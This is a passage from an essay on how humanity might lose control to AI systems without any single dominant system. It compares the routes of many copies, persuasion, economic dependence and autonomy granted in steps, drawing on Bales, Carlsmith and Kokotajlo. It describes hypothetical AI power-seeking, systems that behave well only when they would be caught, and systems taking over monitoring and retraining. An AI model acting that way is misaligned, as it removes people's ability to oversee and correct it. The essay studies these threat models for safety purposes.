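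The versions don't explain why a company's factories could withstand an army, which is an important step in the argument. Competition only gives the company reasons to produce more. The third version has a better answer to the objection, which assumes that humanity would act together. In this version, some people want to close the production web, but governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the large part of humanity that depends on them to survive.

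The companies in the production web cooperate only as suppliers and customers do, so AI systems need not conspire to gain a collective advantage. But they must be able to keep one another running. As long as power stations, chip factories and repairs depend on human workers, those workers can stop the AI systems by staying at home, which is much easier to organise than a war.

### Does power for AI mean less power for people?

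Even if AI systems held most of the world's power, people might not be powerless. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power over people is the ability to make them do things, and if one party has it illegitimately, another is worse off by definition. Power to do things need not come at others' expense, since a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and makes other people more capable too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the power to do things, so it doesn't directly show that people would lose power.

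Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power. AI systems could *dominate* people by controlling them illegitimately, *incapacitate* them by leaving them without the means to build good lives, or *disenfranchise* humanity by leaving it with no say in how civilisation develops.

To dominate people, AI systems would need to be in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where they were strong enough to control people but still gained something from doing so, because people's work was useful or their resistance was dangerous. Much stronger systems might have no reason to control people. Force would also have to work better than trade. If no system had a decisive advantage, people could ally with some AI systems against others, so attacking would be a serious risk and a system might prefer to trade for what it wanted.

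Whether AI systems would incapacitate or disenfranchise people depends mostly on how ambitious the systems' goals are. A system that only has to give advice about one share within the next minute would gain nothing from taking the world's farmland, but a system with the goal of making as much money as possible, forever, might use up all available resources. Bales considers the case for expecting such limitless goals speculative.

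In another of his scenarios, people keep the Earth and weapons destructive enough to deter any attack, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems don't dominate people, who can still run their own affairs, but humanity has lost influence over almost everything that happens from then on. This is the Cold War stalemate on a larger scale, and it could last indefinitely.

Bales's results are reassuring about AI systems that seize power, the only case he sets out to examine, but less so about slower ways of losing control. He briefly mentions that many systems with modest goals could together strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field, and leaves that possibility for others to study. An economy full of automated companies would be much closer to that possibility than to a single insatiable machine.

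### When not even all AI systems together could win

People might instead be able to shut down every AI system tomorrow with tolerable losses, but never agree to do it. The ten banks that all wanted human traders back were in this position. Can such a failure to cooperate last forever if nobody enforces it?

Some have lasted for centuries. Chinese families, for example, bound their daughters' feet, which crippled them, because men from respectable families would not marry women with unbound feet. A family that stopped alone would have ruined its daughter's prospects. According to a 1996 account by the political scientist Gerry Mackie, the custom ended after reformers persuaded families to pledge together neither to bind their daughters' feet nor to let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural area south of Beijing, 99 percent of families followed the custom in 1889 and none did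 in 1919.

The history of foot-binding supports both sides. The practice harmed nearly everyone, yet it lasted for most of a thousand years without a ruler to impose it. It then collapsed within a generation once people found a way to change together. But each new generation could recover because every girl was born with healthy feet. Running a power grid is a skill people have to learn, so recovery could be harder if that skill were lost.

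The arithmetic of the 2 percent chance changes if that chance shrinks over time. If *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance of recovery in year *t*, the probability that people never recover control is roughly

$$e^{-(h_1+h_2+h_3+\dots)}$$

If the yearly chance of recovery stays at 2 percent, the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit and people are certain to recover eventually. If the chance starts at 2 percent and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the sum never exceeds 0.4, and the probability that people never recover is about 67 percent. A failure to cooperate can therefore be permanent without a dominant power if the chance of ending it shrinks fast enough.

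It might shrink because operators retire, as in the model of withdrawal costs, and because Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to respond to people less and less. People may also stop wanting control back. Someone born in 2060 who has never known a company or a ministry run by people might think it old-fashioned for people to run one. If nobody tried to regain control, it could stay lost without anyone having to prevent its recovery.

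People might also see the danger clearly and still not act. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives several reasons why early incidents may not be enough of a warning. Developers may train away the behaviour they can see without changing its cause. More capable systems may get better at behaving well when they would be caught, so incidents become rarer but the systems are no safer. And some people will take the risk anyway. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees would seize power if they could, but they will design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment. Even if the laboratory were careful at first, more and more people would want to use them. He also points to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but countries are still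 arguing about what to do.

Climate change also shows that a temporary failure to cooperate can have permanent results. Countries could still agree to stop burning coal, but a species that has died out in the meantime won't return. The equivalent for AI would be an irreversible act, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

A society that could not survive a sudden AI shutdown could still regain control by training human operators first, unless something prevented this. Failure to cooperate is therefore a convincing reason to expect a long loss of control, but a much weaker reason to expect a permanent one, unless people's ability or desire to regain control also fades.

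### Can a world without a dominant system stay that way?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on worlds in which no one machine wins at the start and many powers coexist. In these worlds, owners copy AI workers until wages fall to what it costs to run a copy. Bostrom also asks whether such a world would last, since one power might win a later technological race, or the powers might sign a treaty strong enough to make them a singleton. People could regain control through such a treaty if they were included in it, but they could lose control for good if the treaty were among AI systems alone.

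In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that one project might pull ahead even if progress was gradual. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, Kokotajlo claimed, a lead of thirty years was often enough to beat everyone. Germany's army of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. At the faster speed, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that size. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

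By early 2021, Kokotajlo had concluded that his "original argument was wrong." He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is three years ahead but needs to be thirty years ahead to dominate. If everyone speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead is enough, but the project's own lead shrinks to less than four months because its rivals can catch up faster. Either way, it has a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. The gap in seconds shrinks if a strong wind pushes both cars, as publicly available research pushes every project.

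That removes much, but not all, of the 2019 argument's force. The wind matters less if most research is secret, and Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. In 2019 he had predicted that the leading companies would "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry about powerful unreleased models, which partly fit that prediction. But both companies have such models, which suggests that neither is alone in the lead.

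Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country, as opposed to a company, could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company might not need to fight a government if it could take one over from inside, through lobbying and activism. That would be easier in a country that already relied on AI to do its work. The Moscow coup plotters of 1991 depended on their soldiers, but if AI systems ran the police, the tax office and the news, a plotter would need only the few models those systems used. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if up to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best models, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything.

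The slow routes and the classical takeover might therefore happen one after the other. People could hand over control while no system was dominant and they could still reverse the loss. A system or small group that later gained a decisive advantage could then make the loss permanent, and it would need a smaller lead because so much of society already ran on AI. This is probably the most serious reason not to dismiss a loss of control just because it is reversible.

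### Replies from the classical side

A defender of Bostrom's argument can accept all this, because in the sequence just described a decisive advantage is still what makes the loss permanent. The defender would then advise preventing anyone from gaining one. But people who waited until a dominant system seemed likely might by then have lost the skills, institutions and independent sources of information they needed to prevent it.

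The defender can also say that a collective advantage is just a decisive advantage with several owners. Ten AI systems that kept a pact excluding people would be a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition. This is a fair point about conspiracies, but it doesn't fit the production web, which has no central authority and no pact. It also doesn't fit the gorillas, which have lost out to humans even though humans have never all acted under a common agreement.

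The choice of words also affects what people do. Someone who fears a single dominant system will want several strong AI systems to balance each other, while those who fear a collective advantage will want people to keep some power that doesn't depend on AI, and will worry that the balancing systems make this harder.

A better reply is that catastrophe is less likely without a decisive advantage, because many systems would have to go wrong at about the same time, or many institutions would have to fail for a very long time. With a decisive advantage, a single misaligned system is enough. Bales's analysis supports the classical side, finding that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about vastly capable systems with limitless goals, and notably weaker if they aren't. Dropping those assumptions makes a loss of control easier to believe in,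 but requires more explanation of why it would be permanent.

Kokotajlo's change of mind suggests that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. By the time of his review, he was thinking less about decisive advantages and more about points of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, whoever is ahead. The scenario he found most plausible at the time was a version of Christiano's, in which many influence-seeking systems fail together.

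Each of the four routes can therefore lead to a permanent loss of control, but only with a premise that the argument for that route doesn't include.

| Route | What would let people recover | Extra premise for permanence | Would anyone then hold a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies | People own most of the computers and do the repairs | AI systems can keep one another running without human workers, and enough of them go wrong together | AI systems collectively, though perhaps no single one |
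| Persuasion | Opinions drift back, and rivals argue | Persuaded people do something that nobody can undo, or no independent voice is left to change anyone's mind | Not necessarily |
| Economic dependence | People can train operators before they switch the systems off | Skills, influence or the wish for control fade faster than people can agree to act | Possibly nobody, unless someone exploits the dependence later |
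| Autonomy granted in steps | Whoever gave a permission can withdraw it | The permissions come to include the means of withdrawing permissions, such as security, monitoring and the training of new models | Whichever systems, or people, control those means |
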